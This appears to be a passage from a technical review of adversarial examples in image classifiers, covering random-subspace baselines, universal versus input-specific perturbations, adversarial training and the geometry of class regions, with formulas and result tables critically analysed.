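Fawzi and colleagues proved how far a single draw can stray from this. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the factor for one flat boundary is between $\sqrt{\zeta_1 d/m}$ and $\sqrt{\zeta_2 d/m}$, with

$$\zeta_1 = \left(1 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \tfrac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right)^{-1}, \qquad
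\zeta_2 = \left(\max\Big(\tfrac1e\,\delta^{2/m},\ 1-\sqrt{2(1-\delta^{2/m})}\Big)\right)^{-1}.$$

Neither constant depends on $d$, and both approach 1 as $m$ grows. In a random subspace of 307 dimensions, a tenth of CIFAR-10's 3,072, the attacker needs about 3.2 times the usual l2 budget. With $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem puts the factor between 2.8 and 3.6 in at least 98% of draws.

They proved a similar result for curved boundaries whose curvature is limited. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its tightest point, on the side with less room. That radius must be at least $5\,\zeta_2\, d/m$ times the distance from the input to the boundary, or about 66 times the distance in the CIFAR-10 example. Smaller subspaces require flatter boundaries because the perturbation has to travel further to reach the boundary.

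Measurements in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis showed that real networks follow the formula well on average. Fawzi and colleagues had already published the same averages, along with the spread between images, which is wider than the geometry predicts. For VGG-19 on ImageNet with a hundredth of the dimensions, the standard deviation was 8% of the predicted factor, whereas the random projection alone would produce only about 2%. A careful study should therefore attack the same images in random subspaces and not rely on the formula alone.

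Dohmatob and colleagues proved a matching upper bound on such an attacker's fooling rate. If $f$ is convex and the unit gradient's projection onto the subspace is never longer than $\alpha$, the fooling rate at budget $\varepsilon$ is at most the share of inputs with a margin of $\alpha\varepsilon$ or less.

The budget determines how demanding the comparison is. With a budget of twice the distance to the boundary, a random subspace needs a quarter of all dimensions to contain an attack on a typical image. At 15 times the distance, which is the universal budget for CaffeNet, it needs only one dimension in 225, or about 670 for an ImageNet photograph. Finding attacks on most images in a subspace of several hundred dimensions would then be unsurprising, provided the attacker can choose a separate perturbation for each image. The learned directions in LIMANS and similar methods should also be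 compared with random ones.

The earlier experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the spectrum of boundary normals (38% against 10%) already includes the right baseline, because a random vector from a random subspace is a random vector.

### A different baseline for each norm

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended the baseline to other norms. They found that the success of projected gradient descent in a random subspace $V$ of the input space $X$ depends on the budget and the dimension almost entirely through one number,

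$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q = 1,$$

where $p$ is the norm that limits the attack. For l2, $p$ and $q$ are both 2, which gives the square root again. For l-infinity, $q$ is 1, so the effective budget shrinks in direct proportion to the number of dimensions.

A linear classifier with score $w^\top x + b$ shows where this comes from. Suppose the attacker may change only a set $I$ of $k$ pixel values out of $d$. Within an lp budget of $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change in the score is $\varepsilon\|w_I\|_q$, where $w_I$ holds the weights of the allowed values. The attack succeeds if

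$$|w^\top x + b| \le \varepsilon\,\|w_I\|_q .$$

If the attacker's set is random, each weight has a probability of $k/d$ of being in it, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_I\|_q^q = \frac kd\sum_{i=1}^d |w_i|^q = \frac kd\,\|w\|_q^q .$$

Taking the $q$-th root gives the factor $(k/d)^{1/q}$. This step is exact for $q = 1$ and approximate for larger $q$, because the root of an average generally differs from the average of the roots. The difference is usually small with hundreds of pixel values.

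With a tenth of CIFAR-10's dimensions, an l-infinity attacker needs 10 times the budget, compared with 3.2 times for an l2 attacker. Both are limited because the subspace contains only about 1/3.2 of the normal's length. The l-infinity attacker also changes a tenth as many values by the same amount, which makes the perturbation's l2 length 3.2 times smaller.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They drew a new random set of pixel values for every image and ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent, with 32 budgets and 32 dimensions on the two smaller datasets and eight of each on ImageNet. For each dimension, they plotted the attack's success against its budget. After they multiplied the budgets by $(k/d)^{1/q}$, the curves nearly coincided on all three datasets, for both l2 and l-infinity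 attacks. They judged the match from the plots. They also had to enlarge the attack's steps, because with some standard step sizes the attack never used its full budget and would have looked weaker than it was.

They report that success drops substantially only when the attacker has less than about a tenth of the dimensions. That threshold depends on the budgets they tried. If an attack has far more budget than it needs, dividing its effective budget by three makes little difference, but if it only just succeeds, losing even half of the dimensions matters. Their success rate also includes images that the network misclassifies without any attack, which are about 27% of the images on ImageNet.

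The rule fails for the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. In this case $q$ is infinite and the factor becomes 1, which would mean that the number of dimensions makes no difference. But the best l1 attack on a linear classifier puts its whole budget on the pixel value with the largest weight. A random tenth of the values usually excludes that one, so the attacker has to use the largest weight that remains. Assuming normally distributed weights, Godfrey and colleagues estimated how much this weakens the attack by comparing the typical maximum of $k$ weights with that of $d$ weights.

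The table applies these formulas to a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs.

| Share of dimensions | Budget factor, l2 | Budget factor, l-infinity | Budget factor, l1 (normal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 1/10 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 100 | 1.7 |

On MNIST, the l1 estimate worked fairly well for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for small to medium ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured success rate fell at the highest budgets. A larger budget can't make the best attack weaker, so the search for attacks was probably failing, as Godfrey and colleagues suspected.

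In the published version, Godfrey and colleagues point out that for norms other than l2, their derivation requires a subspace spanned by pixel axes. A span of singular vectors mixes all the pixels, so the l-infinity baseline's factor of 10 doesn't apply to it. The fair comparison is with random subspaces that also mix the pixels.

### A partial overlap

The most direct evidence on the overlap comes from 2017 measurements of shared curved directions. On LeNet, the subspace spanned by 200 of these directions contained about 41% of the squared length of input-specific perturbations, roughly six times the 6.5% expected for a random subspace of the same dimension.

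If each perturbation follows the normal of a flat boundary, these shares determine how much longer a perturbation must be when an attacker can use only some directions. An attacker who stays inside the shared span needs a perturbation $1/\sqrt{0.41}$, or about 1.6, times as long as the shortest one. In a random span of 200 dimensions, the factor would be 3.9. An attacker who avoids the shared span needs only $1/\sqrt{0.59}$, or 1.3, times the shortest length. On this network, the shared directions help an attacker but aren't necessary, so blocking them would do little to protect single images.

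### Removing seven directions from each attack

In Johnson and Rim's removal test on MNIST, removing seven directions computed for each image cut AutoAttack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

Johnson and Rim computed the directions from an exact way of rewriting the network at one input. Let $z$ be the list of inputs to one layer's units, and let $\sigma$ set the negative ones to zero. Since $|z|$ has the same length as $z$, a reflection can turn one into the other. If $v$ is the unit vector along $z - |z|$, then

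$$|z| = (I - 2vv^\top)z, \qquad \sigma(z) = \tfrac12(z+|z|) = (I - vv^\top)z .$$

For $z = (3, -4, -3)$, the vector $v$ is $(0, -0.8, -0.6)$. Its dot product with $z$ is 5, and subtracting $5v$ from $z$ leaves $(3, 0, 0)$.

A network with $L$ layers of weights has $L-1$ such steps between them. Writing each step as $I - v_\ell v_\ell^\top$ and multiplying everything out gives $2^{L-1}$ terms. One term contains none of the $v_\ell$ and is the same for every input. In each of the others, the input first passes through some of the weight matrices and then meets a factor $v_\ell^\top$, so the term responds to the input only along

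$$W_1^\top W_2^\top\cdots W_\ell^\top v_\ell, \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,L-1 .$$

The whole input-dependent part therefore responds to at most $L-1$ directions, however many pixels the image has. Johnson and Rim's network had two convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in every 2 by 2 block, and two fully connected layers. They rewrote the pooling with $\max(a,b) = a + \sigma(b-a)$, which increased the number of steps from three to seven.

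With the $v_\ell$ held fixed, the rewriting reproduces the network's output at the input but not its derivative there. Adding $(0, 0.06, -0.08)$ to the $z$ above leaves the second and third units negative, so the layer's true output stays at $(3, 0, 0)$. But the change is orthogonal to $v$, so multiplying by $I - vv^\top$ preserves it. The seven directions also don't depend on the label. The algebra doesn't guarantee that an attack works best along them, so the removal test is needed.

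Johnson and Rim conclude that much of the adversarial perturbation lies in the seven-dimensional subspace. Two thirds of the successful attacks failed without it, but this doesn't mean that it contained two thirds of each perturbation. In their results, AutoAttack succeeded on 11.08% of images at a budget of 0.075 of the image's norm and on about 4% at 0.05. The 9.20% success rate after removing the seven directions therefore corresponds to a budget of about 0.07, so removing them weakened the attacks about as much as cutting the original budget of 0.1 by 30%.

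If the boundary is nearly flat and the perturbation follows the gradient, removing a subspace that contains a share $s$ of the gradient's squared length leaves $1-s$ of the attack's effect. The seven directions would then contain about 30% of the gradient's squared length, far more than the 7/784, or 0.9%, expected for a random seven-dimensional subspace. The 30% estimate may be slightly too high, because removing the random subspace also weakened the attacks more than 0.9% would explain. Some perturbations probably only just crossed the boundary, and Johnson and Rim clipped the images again after the removal.

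Seven directions is far fewer than the dozens that Tramèr and colleagues counted around single MNIST images, but much of the difference comes from the budget. Tramèr and colleagues used an l2 budget of 5, while Johnson and Rim used a tenth of the image's norm, or about 0.92. By the lemma on orthogonal directions, the count grows with the square of the budget, so reducing the budget from 5 to 0.92 divides the count by about 30. Tramèr and colleagues' averages of 44.28 and 15.18 would become about 1.5 and 0.5. The two studies used different networks, but in Johnson and Rim's tests AutoAttack failed on most images at the smaller budget, which fits such low counts.

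The two methods also measure different things. A budget of five times the distance to a flat boundary allows 25 orthogonal attacks. If a seven-dimensional subspace contains 30% of the normal's squared length, the remaining 70% is enough for 17 orthogonal attacks outside it, because $0.7 \times 25 = 17.5$. Removing the seven directions from one perturbation can therefore stop that perturbation while leaving the attacker many others. Johnson and Rim didn't run a new attack restricted to the remaining 777 dimensions, which would have measured how much the attacker loses. With 70% of the squared length in those dimensions, the shortest attack there would be only about 1.2 times as long as the shortest unrestricted one.

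Each image has its own seven directions, because the vectors $v_\ell$ depend on which units are negative at that image and by how much. The removal test shows that attacks on single MNIST images depend heavily on a few directions, but it does not show that the images share a subspace. Classifier B from the earlier example would show the same dependence even though its normals are unrelated.

The directions of different images could still overlap, since each is a fixed product of weight matrices multiplied by a vector that varies. If that product stretches a few directions much more than the rest, the results for different images will be pulled towards those few. One could test this by collecting the seven directions from many images, taking their leading singular vectors, and removing the span of those vectors from attacks on new images. If that worked nearly as well as removing each image's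 own seven directions, MNIST attacks would lie largely in a shared subspace.

### What changes when one perturbation must work on many images

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared universal perturbations with perturbations made for single images by what they look like and what a network can learn from them. They grouped 60 ImageNet classes into ten broader ones, such as birds, dogs and trucks, and trained a ResNet-18 that reached 95.7% accuracy. They used projected gradient descent to make both kinds of perturbation and aimed each one at a chosen target class, so that the main difference was the number of images each perturbation had to work on.

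When magnified, universal perturbations showed recognisable pieces of the target class, such as the head of a bird, while input-specific ones looked like noise. To check that the network responded to those pieces, Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from a universal perturbation, scaled them to equal l2 length and tested each alone. The patches that fooled the network most often also looked most like the target class.

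They also shifted the perturbations horizontally and vertically. The effect of input-specific perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% after shifts of more than eight pixels, while universal perturbations kept some of their effect.

This second property follows largely from the requirement that a universal perturbation work on many images, as Park and colleagues sketch. Let $T$ shift an image, and suppose that a universal perturbation $\delta$ works on the shifted image $T(x)$ as well as on $x$. If the network gives the same label wherever an object is, it gives $T(x)+\delta$ the same label as that image shifted back, $x + T^{-1}(\delta)$. The shifted perturbation $T^{-1}(\delta)$ must then work on $x$ too. So the attacks can respond differently to shifting without exploiting two separate weaknesses in the network.

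Shifting a pattern also complicates any measurement based on subspaces, because a detailed pattern can be nearly orthogonal to a copy of itself a few pixels away, even though a person would call them the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the small dot products between universal perturbations from repeated runs as a sign of diversity. Park and colleagues object that their own repeated runs produced visually similar patterns, and doubt that a dot product between pixels is the right measure. If they are right, a shared weakness could spread over many orthogonal directions, and the singular values would understate how much the inputs have in common.

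The largest difference appeared in a test that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues devised. Park and colleagues gave each training image a random target class, added a perturbation towards that class, and relabelled the image as the target. For example, a picture of a dog might have a perturbation towards "bird" and the label "bird". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones. The original content of the images had no relation to the new labels, so the network could learn only from the perturbations.

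With input-specific perturbations, the new network classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly. With universal ones, it reached 23.2%, where guessing would give 10%. The gap was similar on CIFAR-10, at 64.3% against 23.3%. Universal perturbations therefore contain some patterns that help recognise real images, but far fewer than input-specific ones. The universal perturbations also transferred less well to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16.

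Accuracy could also be low because many training images carry the same perturbation, which lets a network memorise a few fixed patterns without learning anything that applies to real birds or dogs. Park and colleagues tried using a larger number of universal perturbations, but this raised accuracy only marginally. Their repeated runs produced similar-looking perturbations, though, so this control may have added little variety.

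Their next experiment is more informative because it moves in steps from one kind of attack to the other. They computed each perturbation jointly for $K$ images and repeated the training test.

| Images per perturbation ($K$) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy had already fallen at two images and collapsed between eight and 32. The early drop does not seem to come from two images having to split the perturbation's budget. When Park and colleagues halved the budget for single images, from 6 to 3, accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than before. Restricting the images to a single class hardly helped, with an accuracy of 23.9%.

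Averaging offers a better explanation for the overall decline. Suppose a tenth of the squared length of each image's attack direction lies along one shared direction, and the rest is unrelated between images. Averaging $K$ such directions preserves the shared part, while the unrelated parts largely cancel. The shared part makes up 10% of the average's squared length for one image, 47% for eight, 78% for 32 and 97% for 256. The tenth is only an illustration, but any partial overlap produces the same trend. On this reading, the results in the table decline because averaging gradually removes the image-specific part, which contained most of what the new network could learn.

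Two other studies suggest what the image-specific part does. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* compares two attacks that aim at the same target scene on a network trained to resist universal perturbations. The input-specific perturbation weakens edges in the image. The universal perturbation can't do this because the attacker doesn't know the image in advance, so the perturbation adds structure from the target scene instead. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) similarly finds that universal perturbations act as features by themselves, while input-specific ones behave like noise when separated from their image and take effect by interacting with it. Edges are in different places in different photographs, so directions that weaken them are unlikely to fit into a small shared subspace. This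 would also explain why input-specific perturbations stop working after a shift of a few pixels.

Park and colleagues didn't measure how much of an input-specific perturbation lies along the universal ones. Their results do rule out that an input-specific attack is just a smaller universal attack, because a new network would then learn about equally well from either. Both kinds of attack can still arise from the patterns a network uses to recognise classes. An attacker who knows the image can exploit nearly all of those patterns, including the evidence for the correct class at its exact position, whereas a universal perturbation can use only the patterns that work on almost any image.

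## What adversarial training changes

Input-specific and universal perturbations exploit partly different patterns, so a defence might stop one but not the other. A defence might also move the decision boundary away from every input without changing which directions lead to it. To find out what adversarial training does, we need to compare networks trained with and without it around single inputs, across inputs and over whole class regions.

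### The boundary moves away from single inputs

Paiton and colleagues compared a naturally trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 with one trained adversarially under an l2 budget of 0.5. They ran their greedy search for orthogonal directions on the same 100 images for both networks. The table gives each network's accuracy when the attacker can use only the first direction or only the tenth.

| l2 budget | Natural, direction 1 | Adversarial, direction 1 | Natural, direction 10 | Adversarial, direction 10 |
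|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 95.25% | 90.83% | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% | 10.48% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 65.40% | 0.0% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 36.33% | 0.0% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 2.72% | 0.0% | 17.26% |

Each percentage is again the network's accuracy without an attack, multiplied by the share of the 100 images that keep their correct label. At a budget of 1, the adversarially trained network still classifies 40 of the images correctly along the first direction and 81 along the tenth. The natural network classifies none correctly along either.

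At a budget of 2, the adversarially trained network is left with 3 and 19 images. The natural network has a similar pattern at a budget of 0.25, with 2 and 11. Adversarial training has therefore moved the boundary about eight times further away, but many directions still lead to it. The search found 50 such directions for every image on both networks.

These directions can't all come from one flat boundary. At least 21 images keep their label along the first direction at a budget of 1 and lose it along the tenth at a budget of 2. If a flat boundary is more than 1 away from an image, at most three orthogonal directions can cross it within a distance of 2, but these images have ten that cross a boundary within that distance, if the directions are in order of distance. So the adversarially trained network has a large adversarial region around many single inputs, as the natural network does.

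Some of the longer perturbations may no longer count as adversarial, because they change what the image shows. On the adversarially trained network, perturbations become noticeable at about the twentieth direction. Paiton and colleagues describe ships that gain parts resembling wheels when the network mislabels them as cars. One of these ships, with a perturbation of length 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance. But a horse with a perturbation of length 1.2 along its first direction is still clearly a horse, so length alone doesn't determine whether a perturbation changes what the image shows.

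The gain was smaller on MNIST. At a budget of 2, accuracy along the first direction was 68.99% for the adversarially trained network and 1.77% for the naturally trained one. Doubling the budget to 4 cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.59%.

Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, especially close to the images. Part of this flattening may be due to scale. If an input is at distance 1 from a circular boundary of radius 2, enlarging everything eight times puts it at distance 8 from a circle of radius 16. The curvature falls from 0.5 to about 0.06, although the shape is the same. Multiplying each curvature by the distance to the boundary would show whether the shape has changed as well.

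Adversarial training usually makes the classes on the other side of the boundary more varied. For each original class, Paiton and colleagues computed the entropy of the wrong labels along the 50 directions, which is higher when the labels are spread more evenly. Adversarial training raised this entropy for eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50 (all but birds and ships), but for only six of ten on a larger WideResNet. Some of the changes on the WideResNet were as small as 0.01, and each class had only ten images, so the evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence on distance.

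### Attacks on different inputs have less in common

The distances don't measure whether inputs share adversarial directions. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* tests this on MNIST by computing its matrix of fast gradient sign perturbations for an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. The singular values fell quickly for the undefended network and more slowly for the adversarially trained one.

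The experiment also tested random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors by adding them to images that weren't used to build the matrix. These vectors fooled the undefended network on 36% of images and the adversarially trained one on 1.7%. The paper concludes that attacks on adversarially trained networks have no shared direction, so no single vector can have a high fooling rate.

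The drop from 36% to 1.7% is poor evidence for this conclusion, because adversarial training also moves the boundary farther from the inputs. If all of classifier A's inputs were five times as far from its boundary, the normals would still lie along one line, but a vector of length 2 would not fool A on any input. A fairer test would lengthen the random vectors used on the undefended network in proportion to the increase in distance to the boundary.

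The singular values are better evidence, since fast gradient sign perturbations have the same size on both networks. But taking the sign of the gradient changes every pixel by the full amount, however little that pixel matters to the network. *Universal Adversarial Training* points out that gradients near unmodified images can become very small after adversarial training with one-step attacks. If many gradient entries are close to zero, their signs may be almost random, which would make the singular values fall more slowly even if the important part of the gradient were shared across images. Repeating the experiment with boundary normals would avoid this problem.

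Zhang, Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that adversarial training makes perturbations easier to separate by class. Their finding and the previous result can both be true, because perturbations that are separable by class can still span many directions. The two experiments also used different datasets.

Another test in the class-wise paper seems to contradict the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured. For each pair of classes, the paper found points on the boundary by moving from images towards their adversarial versions until the two classes scored equally, then fitted one hyperplane to those points. The fit was good (a predicted R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is perfect) for 38 of 81 boundaries on the undefended network and for none on the adversarially trained one. The paper takes this to mean that adversarial training makes boundaries less linear.

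Paiton and colleagues measured how the boundary bends at one point, whereas the hyperplane fit tests whether boundary points near many different images lie on one hyperplane. Classifier B's boundary is perfectly flat near every input, but no single hyperplane fits it because its orientation changes from input to input. Adversarial training would produce both results, and the slower fall in the singular values, if it made the boundary flatter near each image but its orientation less consistent between images. A simpler possible explanation for the poor fit is that fewer attacks succeed on an adversarially trained network, which leaves fewer boundary points for fitting a hyperplane in 784 dimensions.

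### Training against universal perturbations alone

If adversarial training can make attacks less alike, a network might lose its shared weakness while every input remains easy to attack. Training against universal perturbations alone could produce such a network. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each input, whereas *Universal Adversarial Training* minimises the worst average loss that a single perturbation can cause:

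$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

The algorithm keeps one perturbation $\delta$ throughout training. For each batch of images, it adds $\delta$ to all of them and takes one step on the network's parameters to lower the loss. It then takes one step on $\delta$ to raise the average loss and moves $\delta$ back inside the budget. Because the algorithm has no inner loop of attacks on single images, it takes only about twice as much computation as natural training.

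The table gives the accuracy of WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with and without a universal perturbation computed for each network. The l-infinity budget is 8 brightness levels out of 255. The last two rows show versions of universal training that differ in how they update $\delta$.

| Training | Without attack | Under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial, one gradient step | 91.42% | 51.0% |
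| Adversarial, projected gradient descent | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal, Adam updates | 94.28% | 91.6% |
| Universal, gradient sign updates | 93.50% | 91.8% |

Universal training almost eliminates the effect of universal perturbations and lowers ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points. These figures cover only universal attacks, so they don't measure how easily each input can still be attacked with a perturbation made for it alone.

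The network trained with projected gradient descent also resists universal perturbations, because a universal attack can't do better than the best input-specific attacks within the same perturbation budget. This training lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs by eight percentage points. The protection may not extend to the larger budgets common in universal attacks.

Classifiers A and B suggest how training could remove a shared weakness while leaving every input as easy to attack as before. Turning A into B would tilt the boundary differently near each input, which would defeat a universal perturbation without moving the boundary away from any input. A network could also remove only the part of each normal that most inputs share. In either case, the singular values of the boundary normals should fall more slowly after training against universal perturbations, which would be simple to check.

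*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* divides each batch into groups of $s$ images and computes one perturbation per group. With $s=1$, this is ordinary adversarial training. As $s$ grows, the perturbation has to work on more images at once, and the worst loss it can cause gets closer to that of a universal perturbation. The method also caps each image's loss during the attack. Without a cap, a perturbation could cause a high overall loss by making the network extremely confident in wrong labels for a few images while leaving the others correctly classified.

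The paper measures robustness by the size of the smallest universal perturbation found that makes the network misclassify 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, this was 14.9 brightness levels for an undefended network. With $s=64$, it rose to 22.7 without loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 for a network with about 90% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training came within about 5 levels of this at the same accuracy. Training on perturbations computed for single images therefore provides most of the protection against universal ones.

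The paper compares both kinds of attack on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, using a network that labels every pixel. The attacker tries to make the network output one fixed scene, whatever the image shows, and succeeds when at least 95% of the pixel labels match that scene. The table gives the smallest successful perturbation found, in brightness levels.

| Training | Input-specific attack | Universal attack |
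|---|---|---|
| None | about 3 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared adversarial training, $s=5$ | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Shared training makes the perturbation required for a universal attack more than five times as large, but only about doubles the one required for an input-specific attack. Compared with shared training, ordinary adversarial training protects better against input-specific attacks and worse against universal ones. Some of this difference may come from the training budget, which was 30 levels for shared training and 8 for ordinary training. These budgets were chosen so that both networks would perform about equally well on unmodified images. Both methods reduced vulnerability to both kinds of attack in this experiment, but training can reduce one vulnerability much more than the other.

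On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, universal perturbations made the undefended network give nearly all images the same wrong label. After ordinary or shared adversarial training, the wrong labels varied much more. This suggests that adversarial training weakens the dominant labels that make universal attacks so effective on undefended networks. Jetley and colleagues had linked vulnerable directions to the ones a network needs for classification, so the paper recommends repeating their experiments on defended networks.

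Adversarial training can also protect some classes more than others. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a universal perturbation does not attack all classes equally, and they attribute the trained network's uneven robustness to this. They instead train with a separate perturbation for each class, and report better accuracy both on unmodified images and under universal attack.

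Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, start from what a universal perturbation does inside a network. They convert a layer's outputs into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

A layer's entropy is low when a few units dominate the layer. In the deeper layers, images with a universal perturbation aimed at a chosen label had clearly lower entropy than unmodified images. To repair a network, Sun and colleagues change training images by a limited amount to lower the entropy of a late layer, then train the network to label the changed images correctly. This requires no more than 5% of the training data.

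Across seven networks, the repair reduced the average success rate of targeted universal attacks from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on unmodified images fell by about two percentage points. But Sun and colleagues had computed those perturbations for the networks before the repair. When they computed new ones for six of the repaired networks, the average success rate was 23.6%, and on one network it was 40.9%. The repair therefore reduced the shared weakness but did not remove it. Universal attacks that accept any wrong label still had a fooling rate of 30.0% after the repair, down from 90.7%, even without being recomputed.

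The experiments test only universal attacks, so they don't show how well the repaired networks resist input-specific ones. The repair might provide some protection against these, since it computes each low-entropy perturbation for a single image. In this respect it is closer to ordinary adversarial training than to universal training, even though it is meant to defend against universal attacks.

### The region that a network assigns to a class

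In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli measure something larger than the surroundings of an input or the directions that inputs share. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with high confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\}.$$

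Here $D$ is the number of pixel values, $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$, and $p_0$ is usually 0.9. Most of these images need not be recognizable to a person.

To sample the region, Salvatore and colleagues start from an image of random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They change it step by step to raise the probability of class $c$, clipping the pixels to their valid range, and stop once the probability exceeds $p_0$. They repeat this up to a million times and compute the covariance matrix of the resulting images. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances along a set of orthogonal directions. The participation ratio summarises them in one number:

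$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give a participation ratio of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give $100/66$, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is along one direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. Across the 18 networks the paper compares, the ratio falls as robust accuracy rises, reaching about 250 for the most robust ones. ImageNet networks show the same trend. A standard ResNet-50 has a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of a single class.

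Salvatore and colleagues argue that these large regions cause adversarial examples. If the cat region fills almost the whole space of images, every picture of a dog must be close to it. They conclude that a network can't become robust unless its class regions become about as low-dimensional as the corresponding human concepts.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the sampled images vary across the 3,072 directions, so it is not a dimension in the ordinary sense. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so an image just above the confidence threshold stays above it after any small enough change. Away from the edges of the pixel range, the region therefore extends at least a little in every direction, for both robust and standard networks. Random noise, for example, has a ratio of 3,072. Adding the same total variance again along only ten directions reduces the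 ratio to about 40, although the noise still varies in every direction.

The starting noise also affects the participation ratio. If a standard network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the sampled image is still almost entirely noise, so the ratio must be close to its maximum of 3,072. A control experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fits this explanation, because the region for a string of random letters had about the same ratio as the regions for meaningful descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". A ratio close to the maximum shows that confident images lie near almost any noise image, which is a weakness, but it provides little information about the class.

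The fixed threshold may explain part of the difference between networks. Standard networks often have a confidence of at least 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, while robust networks have only 60% to 70% on images they classify correctly. A threshold of 90% therefore selects typical images for a standard network and unusually clear-cut ones for a robust network. Setting each network's threshold at its own typical confidence would show how much of the correlation remains.

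### From correlation to cause

The paper also tests the prediction that points are farther from a class region when the region's participation ratio is lower. The squared distance from random noise to the region was close to zero for the networks with the highest ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. But part of this relation is built into the method, because the same sampling procedure produces both numbers. When the path from the noise to the region is short, the samples remain noise and the ratio is high. The distances seem relevant to real images, since distances from photographs were only slightly smaller than distances from noise, and the two sets of distances were strongly correlated across networks.

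A classifier can have class regions with a high participation ratio and still resist adversarial examples. Suppose a dataset contains only nearly black and nearly white images, and a classifier separates them by whether the average pixel value is above 0.5. Each class region fills almost half of the image space, and its participation ratio is close to 3,072 if confidence rises steeply at the boundary. But every image is far from the boundary, so fooling the classifier requires changing the average pixel value by nearly 0.5. Photographs of cats and dogs are much closer together, so robust networks may need more compact regions for them, but this depends on where the images are as well as on the shape of the regions.

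One network in the paper, with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, does not fit the claim well. Its participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so its frog region is almost as spread out as those of the standard network, although the network as a whole is much more robust. In the most robust network shown, with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the lowest ratios are 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some of the sampled images are recognisable as these animals.

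Adversarial training could explain the correlation across networks, because it moves the boundary away from images, which raises robust accuracy, and may also make class regions less spread out as a side effect. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower the participation ratio. Showing that the ratio itself matters would require lowering it directly, without training on adversarial examples, and checking whether robust accuracy rises. Comparing classes within one network would also help, because the training method is the same for all of them. If spread-out regions cause vulnerability, attacks aimed at "frog" should succeed more often than equally large attacks aimed at "dog" on the network with 43.21% robust accuracy.

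To support the causal step, Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model in which a class region is a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, centred at a random point of the image space. They derive an approximate formula for the average squared distance from a random image to it:

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6} - R\right\}^2 .$$

Each coordinate of the image and of the centre has variance 1/12, so their difference has variance 1/6. In the $D-d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the full difference remains, which gives the first term. In the other $d$ directions, the image is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first part of that distance. Its effective radius $R$ is the root mean square of its half-axis lengths.

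With half-axes between 6 and 30 and $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The formula gives only about 11 in the second case because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, which ignores the short axes. Adding dimensions brings the ellipsoid closer only because each new dimension comes with a long axis. If the ellipsoid is so small that $R$ is close to zero, the two terms add up to $D/6$, or 512, for every value of $d$.

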